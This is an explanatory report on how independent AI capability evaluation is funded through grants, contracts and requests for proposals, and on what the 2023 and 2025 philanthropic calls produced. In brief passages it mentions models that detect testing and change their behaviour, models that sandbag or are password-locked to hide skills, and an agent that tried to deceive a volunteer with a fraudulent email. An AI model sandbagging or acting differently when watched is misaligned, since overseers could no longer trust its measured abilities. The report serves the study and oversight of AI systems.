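# Funding for Independent AI Capability Evaluation: Grants, Government Contracts and Requests for Proposals

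## What is independent capability evaluation, and who pays for it?

In independent capability evaluation, people who do not work for the companies that build AI systems test what those systems can do. They give a system tasks in areas such as programming, hacking or biology and measure how well it does. Some evaluators work in government institutes or universities, but many of the best known belong to small nonprofits. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Foundations, governments, individual donors, investors and AI companies all pay for some of the work. Two prominent nonprofits, METR and Epoch AI, rely mainly on grants and donations.

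### Evaluations and benchmarks

Coefficient Giving, a large US philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, published a call for evaluation projects in 2025. The call uses "evaluation" only for the complete process of measuring what a model can do: the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting of results. A benchmark is one part of that process, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing AI systems.

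Cybench, for example, is a computer security benchmark made up of "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text as proof. The contestant is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads the target's code, tries an attack, looks at the result and tries again until it submits a string or runs out of attempts. The hardest tasks take people days. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a similar test inside the AI company Anthropic in October 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran the company's cybersecurity testing, launched a thousand copies of an AI program against simulated targets with instructions to steal data, and one reported success within minutes.

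A benchmark score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the evaluation was run. Nearly every large developer has reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and readers compare the percentages even though developers have run the test differently. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 post whose writer also drafted OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, Anthropic ran 489 tasks for one model and all 500 for later ones. It also changed the tools the model could use, and it averaged over five attempts for some models and 25 for another. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks.

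Benchmarks also have to be replaced, so a one-time payment is rarely enough. When AI systems score so high on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them, evaluators call it saturated, and somebody has to build a harder one. On FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, the best systems at first scored under 2%. By the time of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, OpenAI's o3 model had reached 25%.

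### Developing tests and assessing a model

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) divides its output into "measurement research" and "applied assessments", a division that holds across the field. Research produces new tasks, methods and general findings that others can apply to future models. METR's best-known result is a research finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months over six years, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports.

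An evaluator typically assesses one company's model, often just before release, and cannot begin until the company provides access. The launch date then limits the time for testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that it received four, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

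The difference matters to funders because a foundation can pay for a new benchmark without any AI company's permission, but it cannot buy early access to an unreleased model. Outsiders have sometimes confused the two activities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and that nobody should describe those models as "audited". METR's priority at the time was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use.

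Developing an evaluation is not always cleanly separate from running it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some methods need reworking for every model. Elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model does not show at first, can take many rounds of trial and error with a particular system. Whoever develops such a method may need as much access to the model as the person who later runs the test.

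### Why outsiders do the testing

AI companies test their own models. They know the systems best, have full access and can do the work comparatively cheaply, but they also stand to gain from a reassuring result. Coefficient Giving's call cites this incentive to play down risks as a reason not to rely on developers' own claims. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Self-testing can go wrong even without bad faith. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in the Mint article that a company in a race can easily talk itself into cutting its tests a little short.

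The companies accept part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, writes that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, use independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some evidence about a model's safety is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company cannot publish it, but an outsider can examine it and publish conclusions.

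Governments and companies have begun to tie decisions to evaluation results. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take a step such as pausing training or tightening security if its model crosses a stated threshold of capability. The promise doesn't take effect if the tests miss that capability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic's policy, as updated that October, was to delay a release if tests showed the model coming close to giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon.

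Current evaluations have limits that call for caution about any single result. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. Coefficient Giving compares current evaluations to snapshots, which show what a model can do today but predict little about its successors. These limits are also the main argument for funding research on evaluation methods, since an assessment can be no better than the methods it uses.

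### Why the work needs outside money

Evaluators usually publish their methods and findings for free. Ministries, newspapers and rival AI companies can all use them, and few would pay if asked. The company that built the model has the most obvious reason to buy an assessment, but an evaluator that depends on repeat orders from AI companies has a motive to give favourable verdicts, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. They treat a self-sustaining market for evaluations as a long-term goal, and suggest that public bodies might cover some of the costs of new evaluators for two to four years until one develops.

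A viable business model for independent evaluators had not developed by October 2026. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), adding that evaluators need such a model.

Evaluation is expensive because good tasks take experts a long time to write and evaluators hire from the same pool as AI companies. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, given how fast pay at AI companies was rising. Business Standard reported that by September 2026 METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite the funds it had raised.

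### The ways of paying

A project grant pays for one defined piece of work, such as a new benchmark, and gives the funder some control over its progress. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), for example, pays its grantees monthly in arrears and expects reports against milestones, according to its *Grants* page. General support is a grant that an organisation may spend on any of its work. The donor gives up control over the details in return for an organisation that can keep its staff between projects and choose its own questions.

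Under a contract, the payer is a customer who specifies a service and receives the result, sometimes in confidence. METR has such a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator. Epoch AI does commissioned work for governments and companies. Its *Our funding* states that Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its clients.

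With a bounty, the payer publishes criteria and pays only for finished work that meets them. METR once bought test tasks this way. The contributor bears the risk of failure and may work for weeks without earning anything.

Support can also come as computing time or free use of a model. AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage, and get outside scrutiny of their systems and some goodwill. An investor buys a share in an evaluation business and expects a profit, so the business has to find paying customers.

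Funders use a request for proposals, a published call describing the work they want and how to apply, to find recipients for either grants or contracts. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that grants encourage new evaluators and experimental methods but give a government less oversight of quality. Joint development under contract is easier to supervise and can draw on classified information, but it requires more coordination and more of the government's own resources.

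### The main payers in late 2026

Payments range from tens of thousands of pounds to a billion dollars. The top figure comes from a single new arrangement, far larger than any other in the field. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. NewsBricks' *Anthropic & Accenture Plan $2Billion Investment in AI Safety* puts the commitment at $1 billion from each firm over five years. Governments also fund testing by their own staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at roughly $10 million.

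| Payer | Example | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI | $70,000 to $22.7 million per grant | Epoch AI |
| Individual donor | Jaan Tallinn's gift to Epoch AI, January 2025 | $600,000; other large individual gifts on Epoch AI's list are $100,000 to $400,000 | Epoch AI |
| Government, funding outside researchers | AISI's Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | AI Security Institute |
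| Government, testing with its own staff | AISI | about £66 million a year | Mint |
| AI company | Anthropic's funding of evaluation with Accenture | $1 billion over five years (exceptional) | NewsBricks |
| Commercial investor | Accenture's own spending on the same programme | $1 billion over five years (exceptional) | NewsBricks |

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **2022:** Beth Barnes leaves OpenAI and founds ARC Evals, the future METR, under the umbrella of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research nonprofit. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* tells the story.
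- **November 2023:** Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, opens a call for benchmarks that test AI agents.
- **December 2023:** ARC Evals becomes a separate organisation and takes the name METR.
- **October 2024:** The Audacious Project, through which several large donors give jointly, raises about $38 million for a testing project by METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of it goes to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).
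- **2025:** Coefficient Giving issues its broader call for work on capability evaluation. In March AISI opens the Challenge Fund, which the UK government describes as a £5 million programme.
- **July 2026:** Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing still rests on AI companies' voluntary cooperation with outsiders.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic and Accenture announce their partnership. Executives of six technology companies sign a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.
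- **October 2026:** Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. Coefficient Giving makes its $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI. The British government promises AISI an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI announces a pilot programme for outside evaluators. Its terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

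## What did the philanthropic requests for proposals ask for, and what did they produce?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened two requests for proposals in November 2023 and another in early 2025. The larger of the 2023 requests funded benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic work, and it closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants. Government institutes used at least two of the resulting benchmarks to test new models before release. AI systems improved so quickly that by February 2025 the funder considered some of the relevant benchmarks saturated or nearly saturated. In its 2025 request, it asked for much harder tasks and for research on evaluation methods and on outsiders' access to models.

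### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Experts disagreed in 2023 about the future of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The funder's slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, contrasted people who expected these models to automate most remote jobs within a few years with people who considered them "a parlor trick". Meanwhile, regulators and AI companies had to make decisions, many of which depended on measurements of what the models could do.

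Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute. Most consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. A few tested agents in video games or text adventures, whose relation to real-world ability is debatable. Most of the rest used small tasks on the web. One of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark, for example, is to find the cafe closest to a university library. Even a perfect score on such tasks would not show whether an agent could do a skilled job. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts of future benchmark scores but still disagreed about the danger.

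The funder wanted benchmarks that would indicate whether and when agents could have very large effects, such as replacing people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market, causing destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, or greatly speeding up research, especially AI research. It offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the costs of computing and using the models. Anyone could apply, and companies could receive grants if they spent the money on the project.

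Each project had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of running at least one agent on them. The agent had to combine a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model selects. The tasks could require results in the physical world. In one of the call's examples, the agent has to prepare a good meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, within a budget and a two-hour limit. It would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human cook.

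Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The call gives the example of a life-satisfaction interview, where an unhappy person may give a cheerful answer because it is socially desirable, which makes the score wrong. For agents, the funder wanted to measure how much impact they would soon have on the world, so it favoured tasks from real professions in an environment as close as possible to the real one. It allowed games but held them to a higher bar, because nobody knows what a given level of skill at chess implies about an agent's effect on the economy, and sceptics and enthusiasts would draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

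Open Philanthropy's call considered a task consequential if an agent that could do it would have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. Its most extreme example was entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to go and make a million dollars. But the call only asked that at least one task in each benchmark take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. Anthropic had chosen a similar level for the tests in its own safety policy, which an expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours.

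On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as agents improve, which gives people some warning. Several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, and Open Philanthropy admitted it was unsure how to prevent more such jumps. It suggested including tasks at every level of difficulty, from a small change in a short program to the overhaul of a large one, and giving partial credit. In a 2023 experiment by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer with a fraudulent email. It researched the person online, wrote a reasonable message and built an unconvincing web page. The researchers graded attempts only as complete, partially complete or incomplete, although agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks. Open Philanthropy thought graders could learn much more from the record of those actions. An expert might estimate from 0 to 100 how close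 the agent came to succeeding, or a grader might count how often a person had to help.

To get these properties, the funder was willing to give up others that benchmark builders usually value. It would accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty tasks. A single task could cost thousands of dollars to run and need a human grader, and the same agent could get different results on different runs. With ten tasks, though, one lucky success raises the score by ten percentage points, and outsiders can rarely afford to repeat an expensive test often enough to find out whether it was luck.

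The call also excluded proposals for better agent designs and question sets for models that only write an answer. It excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, because the funder wanted to know how competent agents are when they do not refuse. Studies of models' values and fairness were also ineligible, as were projects to apply AI in medicine or poor countries.

The call presented METR's tasks as an example to follow and recommended that research groups share tasks in METR's format, which AISI was already using. But the group that became METR could not apply, because Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, who headed METR's parent organisation when she planned it.

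### The companion call on real-world impacts

Open Philanthropy opened a second call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, for ways of finding out what AI can do other than benchmarks. It invited randomised trials, opinion polls, interviews with companies deploying agents, collections of case studies and surveys of expert forecasts. One model for this work was a 2022 study by GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. Programmers with access to GitHub's AI assistant took about an hour to write a simple web server, compared with about two hours for those without it.

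Such a trial measures the difference AI makes to a person doing a job, which researchers can only infer from a benchmark. But its results are harder to compare with those of other trials, and researchers have to repeat it with new participants for each new model. Open Philanthropy expected the quality of proposals to vary more than in the benchmark call and warned that it would reject more of them. It closed the call in May 2024 after granting $2 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on benchmarks. Part of the money went to a panel of experts who were to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

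### The 2025 call

The next call opened at the start of February 2025 and took applications until 1 April, for grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Coefficient Giving saw a particular advantage in the if-then commitments that AI companies had begun to make, which was that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can support the same commitment, since it requires little if no model ever reaches the capability threshold. But the funder worried that evaluators could not yet accurately measure whether a model had reached such a threshold. It asked for work in three areas.

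#### Benchmarks tied to catastrophic risk

The call used "global catastrophic risk" to mean potential harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. Applicants had to show that their tasks measured a capability that plays a direct part in a plausible route to such harm.

AI research was first on the list. An AI system that could do the work of leading AI researchers might speed up progress beyond what society could adapt to. The funder also considered AI research a useful early indicator for other sciences. Machine learning researchers get results quickly, have plenty of data and seldom need a laboratory, so AI systems will probably master that field before biology or weapons development.

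In computer security, the funder wanted tests that covered an attack from start to finish, with scores that an evaluator could compare to the abilities of particular kinds of attacker. It was also interested in agents that quickly learn to win in unfamiliar competitive settings, and in skills that would help an AI system undermine human oversight, such as persuasion or awareness of its own situation. Applicants could propose other capabilities if they explained exactly how these would contribute to a catastrophe.

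The funder wanted results that could "rule in" a serious risk. This requires a test so hard and realistic that passing it is strong evidence that a model can cause serious harm. An easy hacking test is more useful for ruling a risk out. If a model fails it, an evaluator can be fairly confident that the model will not take down a power grid, but a pass tells the evaluator much less, because many harmless systems could also pass.

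This aim explains the most demanding of the required criteria. Benchmarks had to include the hardest tasks needed to carry out the threat in question, probably ones that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. To get a high score, an agent should have to work out for itself which steps are necessary and how they fit together, rather than complete a series of separate exercises.

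Applicants also had to follow good scientific practice. They had to document the model, prompts and supporting software, and keep a representative part of the test private. The private part guards against contamination, which occurs when test tasks end up in a model's training data, so that the model has in effect seen the answers. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination is a likely reason.

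#### The science of evaluation

A model's score depends heavily on what evaluators do to it before and during a test. The call cites a study in which further training raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent's supporting software made no statistically significant difference. When METR later tested OpenAI's o1-preview, changes to similar software helped significantly. A technique that barely helps one model may therefore greatly improve a later model's performance. The funder wanted to know how much each kind of effort adds, and which advances should prompt evaluators to retest older models.

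The funder also hoped to make evaluation cheaper. If scores on simple tests predicted scores on difficult ones, an evaluator could run the difficult tests only when the simple ones gave cause for concern. Earlier research had found that three underlying factors account for language models' scores on many benchmarks, and that these factors rise predictably with the computing power used in training. The funder wanted someone to check whether this pattern held for the next generation of models.

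Results can also mislead because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could, or because a developer may train it to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers have studied this with password-locked models, which hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. In those experiments, additional training could efficiently recover the hidden skill, and the call asked whether evaluators could rely on this method more generally. It also raised the idea of bounties for anyone who gets a higher score from a model than its developer reported, which could show whether companies are testing hard enough.

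#### Access for outsiders

AI companies tighten security as their models become more valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and tighter security can also shut out evaluators. The funder asked researchers to work out what access each type of evaluation requires. Access might mean using only the public interface, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, retraining the model, or inspecting its internal workings. More access usually allows a better test but creates more opportunities for theft.

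A more ambitious solution is to let outsiders verify a result without seeing the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove mathematically that it ran a given test on a given model and got a given score, while keeping the model secret. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer chip, might let an evaluator and a developer run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other. Coefficient Giving conceded that these methods would need significant breakthroughs to work on the largest models, and it asked for estimates of their cost.

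A week before the deadline, the funder had received many strong proposals for new benchmarks but was still looking for good ideas in the other two areas. This may be because many academic groups have built a benchmark, while few have experience with both AI evaluation and cryptography.

### What changed between the calls

| | November 2023 benchmark call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Open | November 2023 to July 2024 | February to April 2025 |
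| Main aim | Show how close agents are to very large effects on jobs, security and research | Measure capabilities relevant to global catastrophes, and improve the methods and access evaluators rely on |
| Eligible work | Benchmarks for AI agents | Benchmarks for AI agents, science of evaluation, access and infrastructure |
| Grant size | $0.3 million to $3 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Probably days or more for a world-class expert |
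| Gradual scoring | One of three top priorities | A bonus |
| Ease of running | Acceptable to sacrifice | A bonus if tasks work with widely used software |

The funder said it chose the new direction because existing benchmarks covered only some of the potential risks, some were saturated or nearly so, and their tasks were not necessarily hard enough to reveal a catastrophic capability. It also had a more definite use for the results. In 2023 it mainly hoped that better measurements would bring experts closer to agreement. By 2025 companies had promised to act if models crossed particular thresholds, and a test of general office skills does not show whether a model has crossed one.

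The 2025 call therefore no longer covered ordinary professional work unless applicants could explain how it contributes to a global catastrophe. A benchmark of accounting tasks, for example, fitted the 2023 call very well but would have needed that explanation in 2025.

Making gradual scoring optional in the 2025 call is harder to defend. If every current system scores zero on a benchmark, the benchmark won't saturate for a while, but it will give little warning before the first system succeeds. The 2023 call addressed this by asking for easier tasks alongside the hardest ones. The 2025 call still encouraged partial credit and noted that subtasks help distinguish between weak systems, but applicants could meet every required criterion without either.

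### The grants and the benchmarks

The 2023 grants included $547,452 from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark, led by Graham Neubig, of web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Open Philanthropy also gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan. Together they account for about 6% of the $25 million. If all the grants fell within the advertised range, the call supported between nine and about 80 projects. Coefficient Giving did not give a comparable total in its notice that the 2025 call had closed.

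The funder's best evidence of success is that governments used the work it funded. AISI and its American counterpart used two benchmarks from the 2023 call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. LAB-Bench covers biologists' skills, such as designing a laboratory protocol or interpreting tables and figures, and Cybench covers hacking. According to Coefficient Giving, evaluators had also privately used other tasks from the call. All this happened within about 15 months of the call's opening, which is fast for a research grant.

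Government use shows that the benchmarks met a need, but not that their results changed any release decision. Neither benchmark directly tested for a catastrophic capability, and Coefficient Giving itself described Cybench as a measure of a "precursor". A model can retrieve every hidden string in Cybench and still be unable to find the kind of unknown flaw in widely used software that only the best hackers discover. Similarly, a model that reads figures and designs protocols well would be useful in a biology laboratory but might not be able to help someone build a weapon. Low scores on these tests were therefore reassuring, while high scores called for further testing.

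### How quickly the benchmarks saturated

By the time of the 2025 call, a revised version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of five LAB-Bench categories. Governments had used LAB-Bench to test that model, so the benchmark was becoming less useful for distinguishing between systems almost as soon as it entered official use.

AI scores also rose on other difficult benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of unpublished doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 raised the best AI score from 56% to 87.7%, while experts with doctorates averaged 69.7%. o3 also scored 25% on FrontierMath, but Coefficient Giving cautioned that OpenAI ran the test itself, had access to the benchmark and let o3 use significantly more computing power than earlier models had used.

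In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath, the math benchmark it runs. The best score at launch was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Tier 4 lasted 14 months, while a grant under the 2023 call could run for 24. A research group that won a two-year grant in July 2025 and aimed its tasks at the level of Tier 4 would still have been working on its benchmark when AI systems surpassed that level. Mathematics may be a special case, since computers can often check the answers and developers can train systems on unlimited practice problems. Tasks in biology or business management give less immediate feedback. Even so, a funder that pays for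 benchmarks on an academic timetable runs a serious risk of getting tests that are out of date on delivery. It can reduce that risk by funding shorter projects, tasks far beyond the reach of current systems, or the addition of new tasks after publication.

A saturated benchmark can no longer rule out a danger in the most advanced models, which is what governments needed it to do. Evaluators can still use it to check smaller or cheaper models, and the date when AI systems mastered it helps show the pace of progress.

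### Do hard benchmarks speed up AI development?

A benchmark that shows where agents fail also gives developers a target. Researchers can use it to compare designs and training methods, and a good score on commercially valuable work may attract investment. Many people who worry about AI think faster progress leaves too little time to make it safe. On that view, a philanthropic funder could do harm by paying for better measurements.

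Cotra accepted a good deal of this argument before she launched the 2023 call. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but she believed that the benefits were greater. She thought that if very capable AI was near, good measurements would convince people of it, and governments and companies could then tie their precautions to specific capabilities. In September 2023 she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, to make sure that most well-informed people in the field would not have stopped the call. Thirty of them answered. Twenty-five considered the call positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. However, 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn. Open Philanthropy then stated in the published call that the risk was real but smaller than the benefits.

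The survey is better evidence of consent than of the effect on AI progress. Cotra chose the participants, and they replied under their own names to a person with considerable influence over grants in their field, so anyone opposed had some reason to soften their answer or not reply. The participants also had no data on how much past benchmarks had sped up research, so they could offer only informed opinions.

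Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was among those with no settled view, feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous capability. These concerns apply whether or not benchmarks speed up AI, and a funder can address them only if someone else, usually a government or a company, is prepared to act on the results.

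The choice of grantees made the original objection more concrete. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software. Narasimhan's declared research interest was developing autonomous systems that can learn and use language. Both were therefore building the kind of system they had received money to measure. The call refused proposals whose main purpose was to improve agents, but this rule is hard to apply in practice because a benchmark needs a reasonably good agent to show what current models can do. Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, told applicants in a webinar that he expected grantees to spend most of their effort on measurement. One argument for choosing people who build agents is that they know where agents fail. A funder can also judge fairly easily whether a grantee has delivered a sound benchmark, which is not true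 of most research.

Private tasks offer some protection because developers cannot train on tasks they have not seen, but outsiders cannot check the quality of a secret test. The 2025 call required some tasks to be private and asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets.

The funder's case seems stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of office work. Few companies would profit from a high score on undermining human oversight, whereas a benchmark of software engineering or accounting measures skills that AI companies hope to sell. In this respect the 2025 call was safer than its predecessor. The important exception was automated AI research, which was first on its list of capabilities to test and which Coefficient Giving acknowledged developers have strong economic reasons to improve. Still, $25 million is very little compared with what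 AI companies spend on development, and they would have found other targets without these benchmarks. The grants probably accelerate AI development only slightly, though nobody has measured the effect.

### Where applicants could go after April 2025

Open Philanthropy closed its *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations with a notice, dated 14 April 2025, directing later applicants to its much broader call on AI governance. That call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, mentions model evaluations under two of its six subject areas, technical governance and company policy, and also covers topics such as international agreements and liability law. The funder usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which suited benchmark projects well enough. But evaluators now had to compete with lawyers and policy researchers,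 and to explain why their work mattered for governance.

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on 25 January 2026, explaining that it wanted its staff to spend less time on the call and more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It said it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when.

Staff time, not money, was the main limit on Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that programme reported $351 million in commitments in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. A grant officer can award far more money in a year through a few large grants than through dozens of small ones, and the funder had begun making larger grants. Its $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI is more than twice the total of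 the 2023 benchmark call.

The closest thing to a successor is Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes it as a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and describes AI as lacking counterparts to aviation's certification authorities and finance's independent auditors. The sums are larger than in any of the earlier calls. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for people still developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more for expansion. Experience in auditing or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) counts in an applicant's favour. The funder will consider ideas not on its list, but may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive.

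The earlier governance call generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, but Tailwind exists to create organisations. An experienced evaluator who wants to start an organisation, or a new team inside an existing one, may now find more money than ever. Tailwind is less well suited to a professor who wants $500,000 for one benchmark, as Neubig did in the 2023 call.

Coefficient Giving also funds training programmes, events and other efforts to build up the field. It lists model evaluation among the areas it wants to strengthen and accepts applications until further notice. This funding can pay for a course on evaluating AI systems, but it is not primarily for evaluation research.

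## How do philanthropic funders choose among applicants with little track record?

Philanthropic funders rely mostly on the judgement of a few people who know the field. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates each promising applicant and makes the case to senior colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, asks about a dozen outsiders to assess applications and combines their preferences with an algorithm. Some smaller funders let one person decide alone, sometimes within days. All of these funders accept substitutes for a track record, such as a pilot study or an experienced adviser. Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, so its staff's opinions affect the field more than those of any other funder.

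### Why ordinary grant review works badly here

A science foundation usually asks several experts with no stake in a proposal to review it and the applicant's published work. This is difficult in AI evaluation because few applicants have published an evaluation, and most people who could judge one belong to the same few dozen organisations. A reviewer who understands a proposal for a hacking benchmark has probably built something similar, and may want the same grant or have worked with the applicant.

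Some funders turn down work they cannot judge. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants programme covering many subjects. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers refused some good ideas because they could not evaluate them in enough depth or had complicated conflicts of interest.

Funding delays are also unusually harmful in this field. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted 14 months before AI systems saturated it. An SFF grant round takes six to eight months, so about half the useful life of such a benchmark could pass before its builders received any money.

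### A programme officer's judgement

Coefficient Giving reviewed applications to its 2025 call for evaluation projects in several steps, and it still follows the later steps for most grants. The timings below come from that call and from Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

1. The applicant sends an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application. Coefficient Giving suggests spending no more than an hour on it and aims to reply within three weeks.
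2. If the EOI succeeds, the applicant usually writes a full proposal, which takes two to six hours. Coefficient Giving again aims to reply within three weeks.
3. A grant investigator discusses the plan, the likely problems and the budget with the applicant, who can still change all of them. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
4. The investigator writes up the case for a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within one or two weeks.
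5. A partner foundation or Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking entity carries out legal checks and pays. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad.

If every step takes as long as Coefficient Giving estimates, the money arrives about three to seven months after the EOI, not counting the time the applicant spends writing. The fourth step is the important decision, because more than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff have conditionally approved were later funded.

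With this method, an investigator can help an inexperienced researcher who has a good idea but an unrealistic budget, and who would probably fail an ordinary review. However, the applicant depends heavily on that one person's interest and understanding.

Coefficient Giving gives no feedback on most expressions of interest, so applicants rejected at this first step rarely learn why. It says it expects many submissions and prefers to spend its time on the most promising ones and on answering everyone promptly. In October 2024, applications to its AI governance call overwhelmed the staff. Coefficient Giving kept the call open but raised its standard, and warned that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further, so applicants rejected that autumn could not tell whether their idea was weak or the staff were short of time.

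Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grantees themselves, so most do not come through an open call. In an earlier description of its process, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said that an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small or the staff knew the organisation well. The grant list in its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $18,548 to SecureBio for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities. An organisation the staff did not know would have had more trouble getting that sum, because the funder prefers first grants of at least $200,000 a year and sends smaller requests to other funders first.

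### Several recommenders and an algorithm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its outside assessors "recommenders". Before they consider an application, it normally needs a "speculation grant", an early payment that one person can approve. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses a group of trusted people to make these grants. According to SFF, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval, which partly makes up for the slow main round. But an unknown applicant normally has to convince one of these grant-makers before reaching the recommenders. The recommenders must at least skim every application that passes this stage, and they choose which ones to study closely.

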